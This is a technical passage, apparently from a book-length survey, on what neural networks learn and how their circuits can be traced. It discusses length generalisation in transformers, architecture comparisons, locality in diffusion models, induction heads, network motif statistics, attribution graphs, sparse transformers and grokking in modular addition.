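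In *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to predict which tasks a transformer can still do on inputs longer than those it was trained on. They designed a small programming language, RASP-L, whose instructions correspond to operations that a transformer can easily learn. They conjectured that a transformer will tend to handle longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length.

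Their experiments supported the conjecture. Small transformers trained on short examples of counting, sorting and finding the most frequent item also worked on longer ones, while those trained on parity and ordinary addition failed. Copying worked when no token appeared twice, because a network can then find the earlier occurrence of the token it has just written and output the token that followed it, as circuits called induction heads do. With repeated tokens, several earlier places match, and copying failed on longer inputs. The team also added labels to addition problems to mark matching digits and reversed the digits of the answer, so that a short program could solve them. The networks then did much better on longer sums.

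Xinting Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) formalised a related idea in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. Their proof concerns an idealised learner that chooses the simplest transformer, by a measure they define, that is consistent with the short examples. Their experiments largely agreed with the proof, but nobody has shown that gradient descent makes the same choice. Both predictions therefore depend on an assumption about learning as well as on the wiring, which doesn't rule out parity by itself.

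### Networks without trained weights

Another way to isolate the wiring is to leave the weights untrained. In *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, Gaier and Ha (2019) searched for architectures that work when every connection has the same weight. They began with very simple networks and tested each with several values of the shared weight. They kept the best networks and varied them by adding units and connections or changing a unit's nonlinear function. Some of the resulting networks could balance a pole, control a simulated two-legged walker or steer a car in a racing game.

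On handwritten digits, one of their networks reached about 92% accuracy when all its connections shared one well-chosen weight, and about 94% after they trained the weights individually. Both results are far above the 10% expected from guessing, but a linear classifier also reaches about 92%, and a small convolutional network exceeds 99%.

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2020), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, left the weights random and learned only which connections to remove. In a large image network, they found a subnetwork of random weights that classified ImageNet photographs about as well as a smaller network with trained weights.

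Both results show that a pattern of connections can supply much of what a network needs to do a task. But both teams chose the pattern using performance on the task, so the results don't show that the networks did without learning. There are about 3 × 10²⁵ ways to choose 30 connections out of 100, which amounts to 85 bits of information, so the pattern can store what would otherwise be in the weights. An ordinary architecture contains much less information of this kind, because its designers specify it in a few lines before training.

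### Different architectures with similar results

If the architecture determined what a network learns, very different architectures should learn different things. A vision transformer, for example, classifies an image by cutting it into patches and treating them as tokens, with no built-in preference for nearby patches. *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), which introduced it, found that it did somewhat worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, but caught up and then overtook them when trained on much larger collections.

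Even when data are plentiful, convolutional networks can perform about as well as vision transformers, which use attention. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, trained convolutional networks on about four billion labelled images, with as much computing power as some large vision transformers, though not the largest. After further training on ImageNet, their best model reached 90.4% accuracy, about the same as published results for transformers trained with similar computing power.

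*Attentive Convolution* (2025) reports a similar result in image generation, using a convolutional layer designed to match the flexibility of attention. Replacing every attention block in an image-generating transformer with this layer improved FID, a standard measure of image quality, from 8.01 to 7.15 (lower is better) and made generation 18% faster. The layer's designers made the comparison themselves, but the result is hard to reconcile with the view that only attention can fill this role.

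Equal accuracy is weak evidence that two networks have learned the same function. Two classifiers that are each 90% accurate could make their mistakes on different images. Diffusion models allow a stricter test because each output is a whole picture. In *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) gave the same starting noise to seven models trained on CIFAR-10, including U-Nets and a transformer. They used a copy-detection network to decide whether two pictures were nearly the same. Even the least similar pair of models produced nearly the same picture for about 70% of 10,000 noise samples. Two older types of image generator, GANs and variational autoencoders, showed no such similarity.

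Diffusion models can produce similar images from the same noise even when they were trained on different images. In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) divided 60,000 photographs of faces into two halves and trained a convolutional network and a transformer on each half. All four models produced similar faces from the same noise, and these faces resembled each other more than they resembled the nearest training images.

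Much of the agreement comes from simple statistics. A linear denoiser uses only the average image and the covariances between pixels from the data. Wang and colleagues found that such a denoiser produced rough versions of the same faces. When they split the photographs so that the two halves had different averages or variances, networks trained on the two halves agreed much less.

### Whether locality comes from the wiring or the data

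The linear denoiser also raises a doubt about Kamb and Ganguli's explanation, because this denoiser can become local without any convolution. Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have an average of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If the noise also has a variance of 1, the best linear estimate of the first pixel is 0.37 times its own noisy value plus 0.28 times its neighbour's. With a noise variance of 0.01, the multipliers are 0.95 and 0.04. If the neighbour were replaced by a distant pixel with a correlation of 0.1, that pixel's multiplier would be only 0.03 even at the higher noise level. The useful neighbourhood is small because distant pixels are weakly correlated, and it shrinks as the noise decreases.

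Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that real networks are local because of the statistics of their training data. They measured how strongly each input pixel affected one output pixel, and found almost the same pattern in a U-Net, a transformer and a linear denoiser. When they altered a dataset so that pixels in a W-shaped pattern were correlated, the influential pixels in a diffusion model trained on it also formed a W. A formula based on the data's correlations matched a trained U-Net better than earlier formulas with hand-designed patches did. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2025) also reports that a variety of architectures share a local bias.

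The W experiment is good evidence that data can determine which pixels matter. But Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, showed that small changes in architecture can have large effects. They trained several U-Nets on the same 1,000 faces and started each from the same noise. A standard design with three pooling layers produced new and fairly realistic faces. With four pooling layers, which let each output depend on a larger area, most of the results were copies of training images. With two pooling layers, the results were badly distorted.

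Two further changes did not change the size of that area. Reducing the number of feature maps made the faces blurry, and circular padding made the network insensitive to location. The data were identical throughout, so their statistics cannot explain the differences. Locality cannot explain all of them either.

### The solution or the cost of reaching it

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the training data constrain what the network learns more in some cases than in others. Suppose a network has to detect a pattern that appears only in the left half of its training images, while the right half is always black. In a fully connected layer, the gradient for each pixel's weight is the unit's error signal multiplied by the pixel's value. For pixels in the right half, that product is always zero, so their weights stay at their random starting values. A convolutional layer learns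 the pattern on the left and detects it on the right too.

More images of the same kind wouldn't remove this difference. The training images never show the pattern in the right half, so the architecture determines what the network does there. If the pattern appeared everywhere in the training images, both networks could learn to detect it everywhere, and the main difference would be that the fully connected one needed far more examples.

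Classifiers trained on billions of varied photographs are close to the second case, which would explain why convolutional networks and transformers end up with similar accuracy. For these classifiers, the architecture mostly affects how much computation they need. Levine and Weiss's 1,000 faces determine much less of what a network learns, and small changes in wiring altered the results. Zhang and colleagues found that agreement between diffusion models is also limited. When the models filled in missing parts of pictures, U-Nets still agreed with each other, as did transformers, but agreement between the two types dropped sharply. One explanation they suggest is that this task gives the denoiser inputs unlike those it had in training.

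Matched comparisons are also hard to make fair, because changing the architecture usually changes the number of parameters and the best step size. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) calls controlled comparison of architectures "delicate" and studies only U-Nets for that reason. It says that the architecture determines which functions are available and the optimiser selects one of them. On that view, even a perfect account of the architecture would not explain why the optimiser selects a particular function.

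Simon and colleagues treat similarities between architectures as evidence that a general theory of learning is possible. Such a theory may be possible for average behaviour on familiar data, but the experiments with longer inputs show why it would not be enough to predict every answer. No training set contains sums of every length, so a transformer's answers to sums longer than those it was trained on always depend partly on which procedures its architecture makes easy to learn.

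## Circuits and recurring connection patterns in trained networks

Training sets the strength, or weight, of each connection that a network's architecture allows. Researchers can try to trace the procedure a trained network uses through these weights. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed doing this one circuit at a time. A circuit is a set of features, together with the weights between them, that carries out an identifiable computation. A motif is a connection pattern that recurs in many circuits. They borrowed the term from biology and thought that motifs might eventually matter more than any single circuit, because understanding a motif makes it easier to understand each circuit that contains it.

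### Curve detectors and dog heads

Olah and colleagues mostly studied InceptionV1, an image network trained on ImageNet. One of its early layers contains a family of units that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, with each unit responding to a different angle. These units get most of their input from cruder curve and line detectors in earlier layers. The weights from a crude curve detector to a full detector at the same angle form a 5 by 5 grid, and the large positive weights in that grid lie along a curve. The full detector therefore responds when short pieces of curve line up into a longer one. Crude detectors for the opposite angle have negative weights at the same points, so they suppress the full detector.

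To test this account, Olah and colleagues set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, and the result behaved much like the original. They also said that many smaller weights remained unexplained.

The grids for detectors at other angles are roughly rotated copies of the same grid. Convolution applies each detector at every position but not at every angle, so InceptionV1 must have learned this rotational symmetry during training. Olah and colleagues call the motif equivariance. Equivariance shortens the description of the network, since one circuit and a list of angles cover the whole family.

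Another motif, which they call "unioning over cases", appears in the units that recognise dogs. Over three layers, InceptionV1 has one pathway for dog heads facing left and a mirror-image pathway for heads facing right. The two inhibit each other, and later units combine them to respond to a head facing either way. In a simplified version, L and R are the evidence for each direction:

left = max(0, L − R)

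right = max(0, R − L)

head = left + right

A head facing left (L = 1, R = 0) gives an output of 1, and so does a head facing right. Equal evidence for both gives 0. This is the earlier two-unit network for absolute values, with L − R as its input. The real circuit is more complicated, because some connections bypass the two pathways. A network could instead recognise dogs with a unit that responds to eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement, and Olah and colleagues were surprised that gradient descent had produced a more orderly circuit.

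The last motif is superposition. InceptionV1 has a unit that recognizes cars by detecting windows above wheels, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs. Circuits are difficult to trace through such units. If two connected units each represent five features, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between features.

### The induction head

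The best-understood circuit in language models continues a repeated sequence. If a text contains "A B" and "A" appears again later, the circuit raises the model's probability that "B" comes next. It needs two attention heads in different layers, and researchers call the later one an induction head.

To see how it works, one needs the parts of an attention head. From the vector xᵢ of the token at position i, the head computes a query, and from each vector xⱼ up to that position it computes a key and a value:

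qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ

kⱼ = W_K xⱼ

vⱼ = W_V xⱼ

The score for attending from i to j is the product qᵢ · kⱼ, which is large when the query and the key match. The head adds up the values in proportions set by these scores, multiplies the sum by a fourth matrix and adds the result to the vector at position i. Researchers say a head "reads" what its matrices pick out of the vectors and "writes" what it adds. The query and key determine which positions the information comes from, and the value determines what information moves.

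Suppose a network has to continue the text "Zorn Pell left when Zorn", where Zorn Pell is an invented person and each word is one token. At the start, each token's vector contains only that token's identity and position.

The earlier of the two heads is a previous-token head. Its query at position i matches the key at position i − 1, whatever the words are, so every token attends to the one before it. The value is the identity of that previous token, which the head writes into a separate part of the vector:

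| Position | Token | Contents of the vector after the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Zorn | current: Zorn |
| 2 | Pell | current: Pell; previous: Zorn |
| 3 | left | current: left; previous: Pell |
| 4 | when | current: when; previous: left |
| 5 | Zorn | current: Zorn; previous: when |

The induction head, in a later layer, computes its query from the current token and its keys from the "previous" entries. At position 5 the query is "Zorn", and only the key at position 2 matches. The head attends to position 2, copies the token there, "Pell", and writes it to position 5 in a direction that raises the probability of "Pell" as the next word. This works even if the name never appeared in training. If the text had also mentioned a Zorn Quill, two keys would match and the head would split its attention between the surnames.

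A single layer of attention cannot do this in general. The texts "Zorn Pell Mara Quill Zorn" and "Zorn Quill Mara Pell Zorn" should continue with "Pell" and "Quill" respectively. In the first layer, the vector for "Pell" contains nothing about the word before it. Ignoring positions, a head at the last token therefore receives the same set of vectors in both texts and gives the same output. It can attend to the earlier "Zorn", because that token matches, but the value there contains only "Zorn" and not the word that follows. Position information would help if the repeat always came at the same distance. A one-layer network could also use brute force, with a head for every position and a large feed-forward part to compare what the heads fetched. In a two-layer network, the previous-token head copies each word one place to the right in the first layer, before a second-layer head searches for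 the match.

The connection between the two heads is called K-composition, because the earlier head's output enters the keys of the later one. The 2021 framework by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues also describes Q-composition and V-composition, in which the earlier output enters the queries or the values. All three can connect any two heads, so they can recur in circuits that don't involve repeated names.

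### Counting patterns in a wiring diagram

Olah and colleagues recognised their motifs by eye. Network scientists count them instead, and can do so in any diagram of nodes and directed links without knowing what the nodes do. They choose a small subgraph, such as the feedforward loop, in which A connects to B, B connects to C, and A also connects directly to C. They count how often it occurs, then compare that count with the counts in randomised versions of the same diagram:

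z = (count in the real network − average count in random networks) / standard deviation in random networks

If a diagram contains 64 feedforward loops, and its randomised versions contain 40 on average with a standard deviation of 6, its z-score for that loop is 4. *Graph and Network Theory in Physics* (2013) lists feedforward loops as motifs of gene regulation, neurons and electronic circuits, and simple chains of three as motifs of food webs. According to *Characterization of complex networks*, researchers also compare the z-scores of many subgraphs and group networks with similar profiles into families.

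The result depends on the randomisation method. The usual one, described in *Topological basis of signal integration in the transcriptional-regulatory network of the yeast*, is to pick two links at random, A → B and C → D, and replace them with A → D and C → B. Every node keeps the same number of incoming and outgoing links (its degrees), but repeated swaps gradually erase the rest of the pattern. For the yeast network, the researchers made 100 randomised copies and moved each link about 60 times per copy.

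Keeping the degrees matters because a few highly connected nodes can produce many copies of a pattern by themselves. A node with k outgoing links forms k(k − 1)/2 diverging pairs, in which one node connects to two others. Ten links spread evenly over five nodes give five such pairs. If one node has six of the links and the other four have one each, there are 15.

Zahn, Daniel and Kutz (2024), in *Motif distribution and function of sparse deep neural networks*, applied the method to 350 small networks trained to work out the forces that would move a simulated hawkmoth from one state to another. They repeatedly removed the smallest weights and retrained each network until about 6,600 of its original 330,000 connections (2%) remained. They then counted eight kinds of subgraph in each network and compared the counts with those in 1,000 random networks. Chains were much rarer than in the random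 networks and the other patterns much more common, with typical z-scores beyond 10 in either direction. The profiles were similar in all 350 networks, although each had started training from different random weights.

However, the random networks matched only the number of units and connections in each layer, not the number of incoming and outgoing connections of each unit (its degrees). Five of the eight counts depend only on those degrees. For instance, the number of three-unit chains is the sum, over all units, of incoming connections times outgoing connections. If Zahn and colleagues had kept the degrees fixed, these five counts would have been identical in every random network. Their high scores therefore show that pruning leaves connections unevenly distributed among the units, which is a simpler regularity than a preference for particular circuits. The other three patterns (longer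 chains, pairs of units that connect to the same two units, and pairs of units joined by two separate routes) could still be informative. All the trained networks also learned the same task and were pruned by the same method, so either might explain why their profiles are similar.

The method works badly on unpruned networks. In a fully connected layer every possible connection exists, so every randomised version is identical to the original, the standard deviation is zero and z is undefined. Researchers therefore have to decide how large a weight must be to count as a connection. In *Emergence of Network Motifs in Deep Neural Networks*, Zambra, Testolin and Maritan (2019) studied a classifier with 860 weights and admitted that they had chosen this threshold by rule of thumb. Among the most significant patterns was the diamond, in which one unit connects to two others that both connect to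 a fourth. But with two of their three ways of setting the starting weights, the diamond already stood out before training, and they could not rule out that the layered architecture alone favours it.

Counting links also ignores the sizes and signs of the weights. The two earlier networks, one computing the absolute value of x and the other computing x itself, have the same diagram and differ in the sign of one weight, so counting subgraphs cannot distinguish them.

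Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, avoids the threshold by giving every possible connection a graded score. If W is the matrix with which one component writes to the residual stream and R the matrix with which a later component reads from it, the score is:

C = |RW| / (|R| |W|)

Here |·| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. When one component writes in a single direction and another reads from a single direction, C is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between those directions. If the writer uses the direction (1, 0) and the reader uses (0.6, 0.8), C is 0.6. For randomly oriented components in a stream with d dimensions, C² averages 1/d. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so a typical score by chance is about 0.04. Wang also calculates how much C² varies by chance, so each connection can be given a z-score.

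In the models tested, 70% to 89% of attention head pairs were either much more or much less aligned than chance would predict. The strongest connections included the known induction circuits, although Wang had not designed the method to find them. When Wang grouped heads by their scores, one group contained all five induction heads, and disabling that group removed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy from earlier text. In six models with between 124 million and 6.9 billion parameters, deleting two dimensions of the residual stream, chosen using the scores, removed 82% to 96% of that ability.

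These experiments confirm that connection strengths contain information about function. But if most pairs of heads score far from chance, a significant score is not enough to identify a circuit. Wang's map shows which connections the weights allow, whether or not the model uses them on a particular text.

### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs show which features affected a model's answer to a particular text. *Circuit Tracing* introduced them for an 18-layer language model, and Anthropic's researchers also applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the company had released to the public in 2024.

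Researchers first build a replacement model by substituting a cross-layer transcoder for the feed-forward layers. A transcoder is like a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict what the feed-forward layers add to the residual stream instead of reconstructing its own input. Each feature activates at one layer and can contribute to that layer and all later ones. Researchers then run the original model on a text and freeze its attention proportions at their values from that run. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) notes that this makes the paths between features linear, so the effect of one feature on another is a simple product.

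Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A "Dallas" feature with strength 2 might connect to a "Texas" feature with a total weight of 0.6 across all paths, and so contribute 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. If a "state" feature adds 0.5 and everything else subtracts 0.2, the total is 1.5, most of it from "Dallas". The graph has one arrow for each contribution. Researchers delete the weak arrows, group similar features and interpret the rest. They then change some of the features in the original model to check whether its answer changes as the graph predicts.

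This method produced evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku picks a rhyming word before it writes the line ending with that word. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) call this planning only if a feature represents the word before the model writes it and also affects which word the model writes.

The researchers said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples were among the successes. The figure is their own judgement of their method, but it is still useful because few papers on circuits report how often their methods fail.

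Some of the gaps result from the method itself. It freezes the attention proportions, so a graph can show that information moved from one token to another but not why the head attended there. For the text about Zorn Pell, the graph would show "Pell" reaching the last position but omit the match between query and key, which is the interesting part of an induction head. Later work has extended the graphs to cover that step, but the resulting attention circuits are usually not simple. The replacement model's errors also enter the graph as contributions that nobody can interpret.

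Each graph also describes a single text. A circuit that holds for every text is hard to read directly from the transcoder's weights, because they contain so many spurious connections that researchers need a particular prompt to see which ones matter. Anthropic (2025) released software that produces attribution graphs for openly available models, so other groups can check such results on models they run themselves.

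### Language models trained with few connections

The weights of an ordinary language model are hard to read partly because nearly all of them are in use. To avoid this, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so a typical unit had few connections, which made it hard for the model to spread a feature over many units.

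They then looked for the circuits behind 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could do it with every other part frozen at its average activation. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right token. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit from the model badly damaged performance on the task.

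The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections, where a node is a single unit or a single channel through which a layer or head reads or writes. In the earliest feed-forward layer, one unit is positive for any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first unit as its key and the second as its value, so it attends to the opening mark wherever it is and copies its type to the end of the string. The four main parts have 41 connections to the rest of the model, so the circuit is fairly isolated even when all of these are counted, not just the 9 that matter for quotation marks.

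Gao and colleagues also worked out how a model closes a list with either one bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head responds if the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. The average falls as the list gets longer. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single open bracket among 10. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would wrongly use one bracket on long nested lists, and it did. This was a harder test of the circuit than accounting for the examples used to find it. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

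A third circuit tracks whether a variable called "current" is a set or a string. An early head copies the variable's name into the token that gives its type. When the name appears again, a later head uses it to find that token and copies the type to the end. This is nearly the same as the induction circuit, though Gao and colleagues do not make the comparison. In both circuits, one head attaches a label to a neighbouring token and a later head uses the label to find that token, but this task involves no repeated sequence.

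*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of comparable ability. With the total number of parameters fixed, making the weights sparser shrinks the circuits but raises the loss. Making the models larger improves both circuit size and loss, but Gao and colleagues could not go beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters without losing interpretability. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones. They picked the three circuits because the circuits looked simple, and each still took about a day of a researcher's time.

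Sparse models are impractical for serious work, so their value depends on what researchers can learn from them about ordinary models. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the quotation-mark feature in the sparse model and carried the change across to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The researchers call these results preliminary.

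### Whether a circuit belongs to one task

Researchers usually test a circuit by checking that it can do the task alone and that the model fails without it. We could still learn little about the task from a circuit that passes both tests, for example if it consisted of parts the model needs for everything. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) checked for this in five ordinary language models on six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they used an automatic method to find the most important 10% of parts. They defined the task's circuit as the parts that appeared in at least half of these sets.

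When the parts were whole attention heads and feed-forward layers, the circuits were consistent across examples. With one method, the task's circuit made up a median of 89% of the parts found for a single example. But the circuits were hardly specific to their tasks. Disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. Most of these circuits shared the same feed-forward layers.

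When the parts were single units, the pattern reversed. Disabling a task's own units did much more damage than disabling another task's, but the shared circuit covered only about 4% of the units found for any one example. This small overlap is not very surprising for science questions, since a question about magnets and one about plants require different facts. It also fits with the roughly 200 units that Arora and colleagues found for verb agreement, a much narrower task.

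The choice of method also mattered. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between circuits found by two automatic methods, dividing the number of shared parts by the number of parts in at least one of the circuits. For the same task, the overlap between the two methods was 0.23. For two different tasks, the overlap within one of the methods was 0.56. If every circuit had 100 parts, the two methods' circuits for the same task would share about 37 parts, while that one method's circuits for two different tasks would share about 72. The circuit reported for a task therefore partly reflects the choice of method. This is less of a concern for the induction circuit or the quotation-mark circuit, because researchers know what each part does and have tested predictions that follow from it.

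### Whether different networks learn the same circuits

Studying one network closely is most useful if others turn out to be similar. Olah and colleagues' third claim, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. They had found curve detectors, and units that respond to fine texture on one side and smooth areas on the other, in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network. The same low-level features also appeared in networks trained to recognise places instead of objects. They called this evidence anecdotal. They wrote that showing a circuit is universal would require finding matching features over several layers of many models, then showing that the same pattern of weights connects them.

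Induction heads come closest to meeting that standard in language models. Wang's six models include versions of both GPT-2 and Pythia, which different developers trained on different text. In all six, copying depended on a small subspace that the same procedure could find from the weights. Wang also cites work by Gurnee and colleagues that found families of individual units with the same function in different models, though this doesn't mean that most units have a counterpart. The result for the 350 hawkmoth networks, which differed only in their random starting weights, concerns how often patterns occur, not whether any particular circuit is present.

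Many researchers instead compare whole layers by giving two networks the same inputs and measuring how similar the layers' representations are. How similar they appear depends on what the researchers measure.

Suppose a network has two hidden units and represents four images by the activations (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). A second network represents the same images by these points rotated by 45 degrees. The distances between images are identical in the two networks, but their individual units match only partially, because no unit in one network has a correlation above 0.71 with any unit in the other.

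Measures based on distance can give different results for the same networks. Suppose two networks both place cats next to dogs, cars next to buses and apples next to pears, but the vehicles are closer to the animals than the fruit is in one network, and the fruit is closer in the other. A measure that checks only whether each item has the same nearest neighbour gives a perfect score, while a measure that uses all the distances gives a lower one. Two networks could therefore match in which items they place closest together but differ in how they arrange the groups.

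Some measures also give high scores to large networks automatically. A common test is whether a weighted sum of one network's units can predict a unit in the other. With 4,096 units and only 1,000 images, such a sum can normally match any list of 1,000 numbers exactly, even if the network is untrained. Larger models may therefore seem to converge on this test because they have more units to combine. Testing the prediction on new images removes this effect, as does comparing the score with that of random representations, much as the z-score does for subgraphs.

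Networks can reach the same features by different routes, so similar representations would not prove that their circuits are the same. Olah and colleagues said that the study of circuits could continue without universality but would have to change. If universality is true in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and use it for every new model. If it is mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that developers do not replace them every year.

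## How circuits form during training

Researchers usually look for circuits in a network that has finished training. They can delete or change parts of the network to show that it uses a circuit, but this doesn't show why training produced that circuit or whether the task required it. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, criticised this habit in *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient. She argues that someone who ignores how a network developed during training will struggle to tell a useful analysis from a pleasing story.

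### Saphra's comparison with evolution

Saphra thinks that people can misunderstand parts of a network if they ignore how those parts developed. In the same way, a small bird that feeds a cuckoo chick is being tricked, as the evolution of the cuckoo's habit shows, but for centuries Europeans took it as an example of hospitality. A part of a network may be a leftover from early training, like the human tailbone, or a side effect that never mattered. Other parts may depend on something that had to develop first, as complex eyes depended on light sensing.

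In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Naomi Saphra pointed to the selective units in image classifiers, which look essential even though networks can do better without them. She also distrusts deletion experiments on trained networks, because disabling a unit might ruin a model's French only because the unit interacts with many others.

Saphra recommends repeating an analysis on checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. If a structure is responsible for an ability, the two should appear at about the same time. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Saphra and her colleagues found this pattern in a masked language model, which learns to fill in missing words. The model's grammar improved sharply just after an internal structure formed. They also suppressed the structure during training and found that the grammatical abilities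 depended on it.

That second experiment matters because two things can appear together without one causing the other. Saphra agrees that causal claims need interventions, and says that gradient descent is not literally evolution. Machine-learning researchers can rerun training with one condition changed, which biologists can rarely do with evolution. But retraining a large model is expensive, and companies rarely release checkpoints, so the most complete training histories come from small networks.

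### A network that adds on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 wraps around to 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. Their learning rule included weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

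The network had memorised its training sums after about 1,400 epochs, or passes through the training data. It still got most other sums wrong until around epoch 10,000, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the trained network adds. It places each number n on a circle at an angle of 360° × kn/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. With k = 14, the number 100 is at 140° and 20 is at 172°. The two angles add up to 312°, which is the angle for 7. The network adds the angles by using two identities from trigonometry:

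cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The attention heads and units supply the products. The output weights then give each possible answer a score, which is the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The right answer scores 1, but at frequency 14 the number 15 is only 3° away from 7 and scores 0.998. The network avoids such near-ties by adding up the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the scores for 100 + 20 are:

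| Possible answer | Frequency 14 | Frequency 35 | All five added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 8 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −1.97 |
| 15 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 1.40 |
| 23 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer scores higher than 23 does.

The evidence for this account is unusually complete. A simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency closely fits 433 of the 512 units. Nanda and colleagues also found that removing the five frequencies from the output made the network do worse than guessing, while removing everything else reduced its loss by 70%.

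### Progress before the jump in accuracy

Once the researchers knew the algorithm, they could look for it at earlier checkpoints. They measured the restricted loss, which is the loss with only the five frequencies left in the output. They also measured the excluded loss, which is the loss on the training sums with only those five frequencies removed. A network that has memorised its sums should hardly depend on the five frequencies, so its excluded loss should be low.

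Until epoch 1,400, the excluded loss fell along with the training loss, as expected if the network was memorising. Over the next 8,000 epochs, the training and test losses barely changed, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. The network was gradually switching to the circular algorithm. The test loss dropped suddenly only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay removed what remained of the memorised solution.

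So the jump in accuracy came at the end of a gradual process. But the researchers could compute the two measures only once they knew the final frequencies, and neither measure predicts when the jump will come. The delay also depends on the training method and the amount of data. Nanda and colleagues found no delayed generalisation without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (a restraint on how the network fits its training data). With enough training sums, the test loss fell together with the training loss.

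### Deriving the circuit from gradient descent

Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a circuit from a trained network. More recently, theorists have tried to derive the same circuit from the data and the learning rule.

The data help explain why the network uses waves. If the first number is fixed at x, the correct answer is the second number shifted by x places. Shifting a wave around the circle produces another wave of the same frequency, so the shift does not mix frequencies. The derivation in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts from how often each answer occurs with each input and does not assume waves. While the weights are small, gradient descent changes each frequency almost independently. Wang, Yao and colleagues used the same method to predict which frequencies would appear in a network trained on a different operation, XOR, and observed them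 in experiments.

A different operation can also require a different kind of wave. In arithmetic on remainders after division by 7, each number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 2 is 3², 6 is 3³, and their product, 5, is 3⁵. Multiplying the numbers therefore means adding their exponents. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a transformer trained on modular multiplication uses this method. Earlier researchers had looked for waves in the ordinary order of the numbers, found a confusing mixture of frequencies, and concluded that the network used a less interpretable algorithm.

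He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain why each unit ends up with a single frequency. They study a two-layer network whose units square their weighted sums. Each unit has one input weight for each number. Listed in order, these weights form a mixture of waves, as do the output weights. A wave's phase is its starting angle. Squaring the sum of two input waves, one for x and one for y, produces a wave in x + y with twice the input phase. For the unit to favour the right answer, its output wave should have that doubled phase.

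Let u and v be the strengths of one frequency in the input and output weights, D the difference between the actual output phase and the doubled input phase, and p the number of numbers. Early in training:

du/dt ≈ 2p × u × v × cos D

dv/dt ≈ p × u² × cos D

Training also brings D towards zero. Suppose D is already zero and u is √2 times v. That ratio then stays fixed, and the second equation becomes dv/dt = 2pv². If a frequency starts at strength v₀, its strength at time t is:

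v = 1 / (1/v₀ − 2pt)

If two frequencies in the same unit start at 0.010 and 0.012, they reach 0.05 and 0.30 by the time 2pt reaches 80, so a 20% lead becomes a factor of six. In the deep linear network, early growth was proportional to a mode's strength, so two modes equally strong in the data would have kept the same ratio. Here growth is proportional to the square of the strength, so the ratio increases. The random starting weights determine which frequency dominates.

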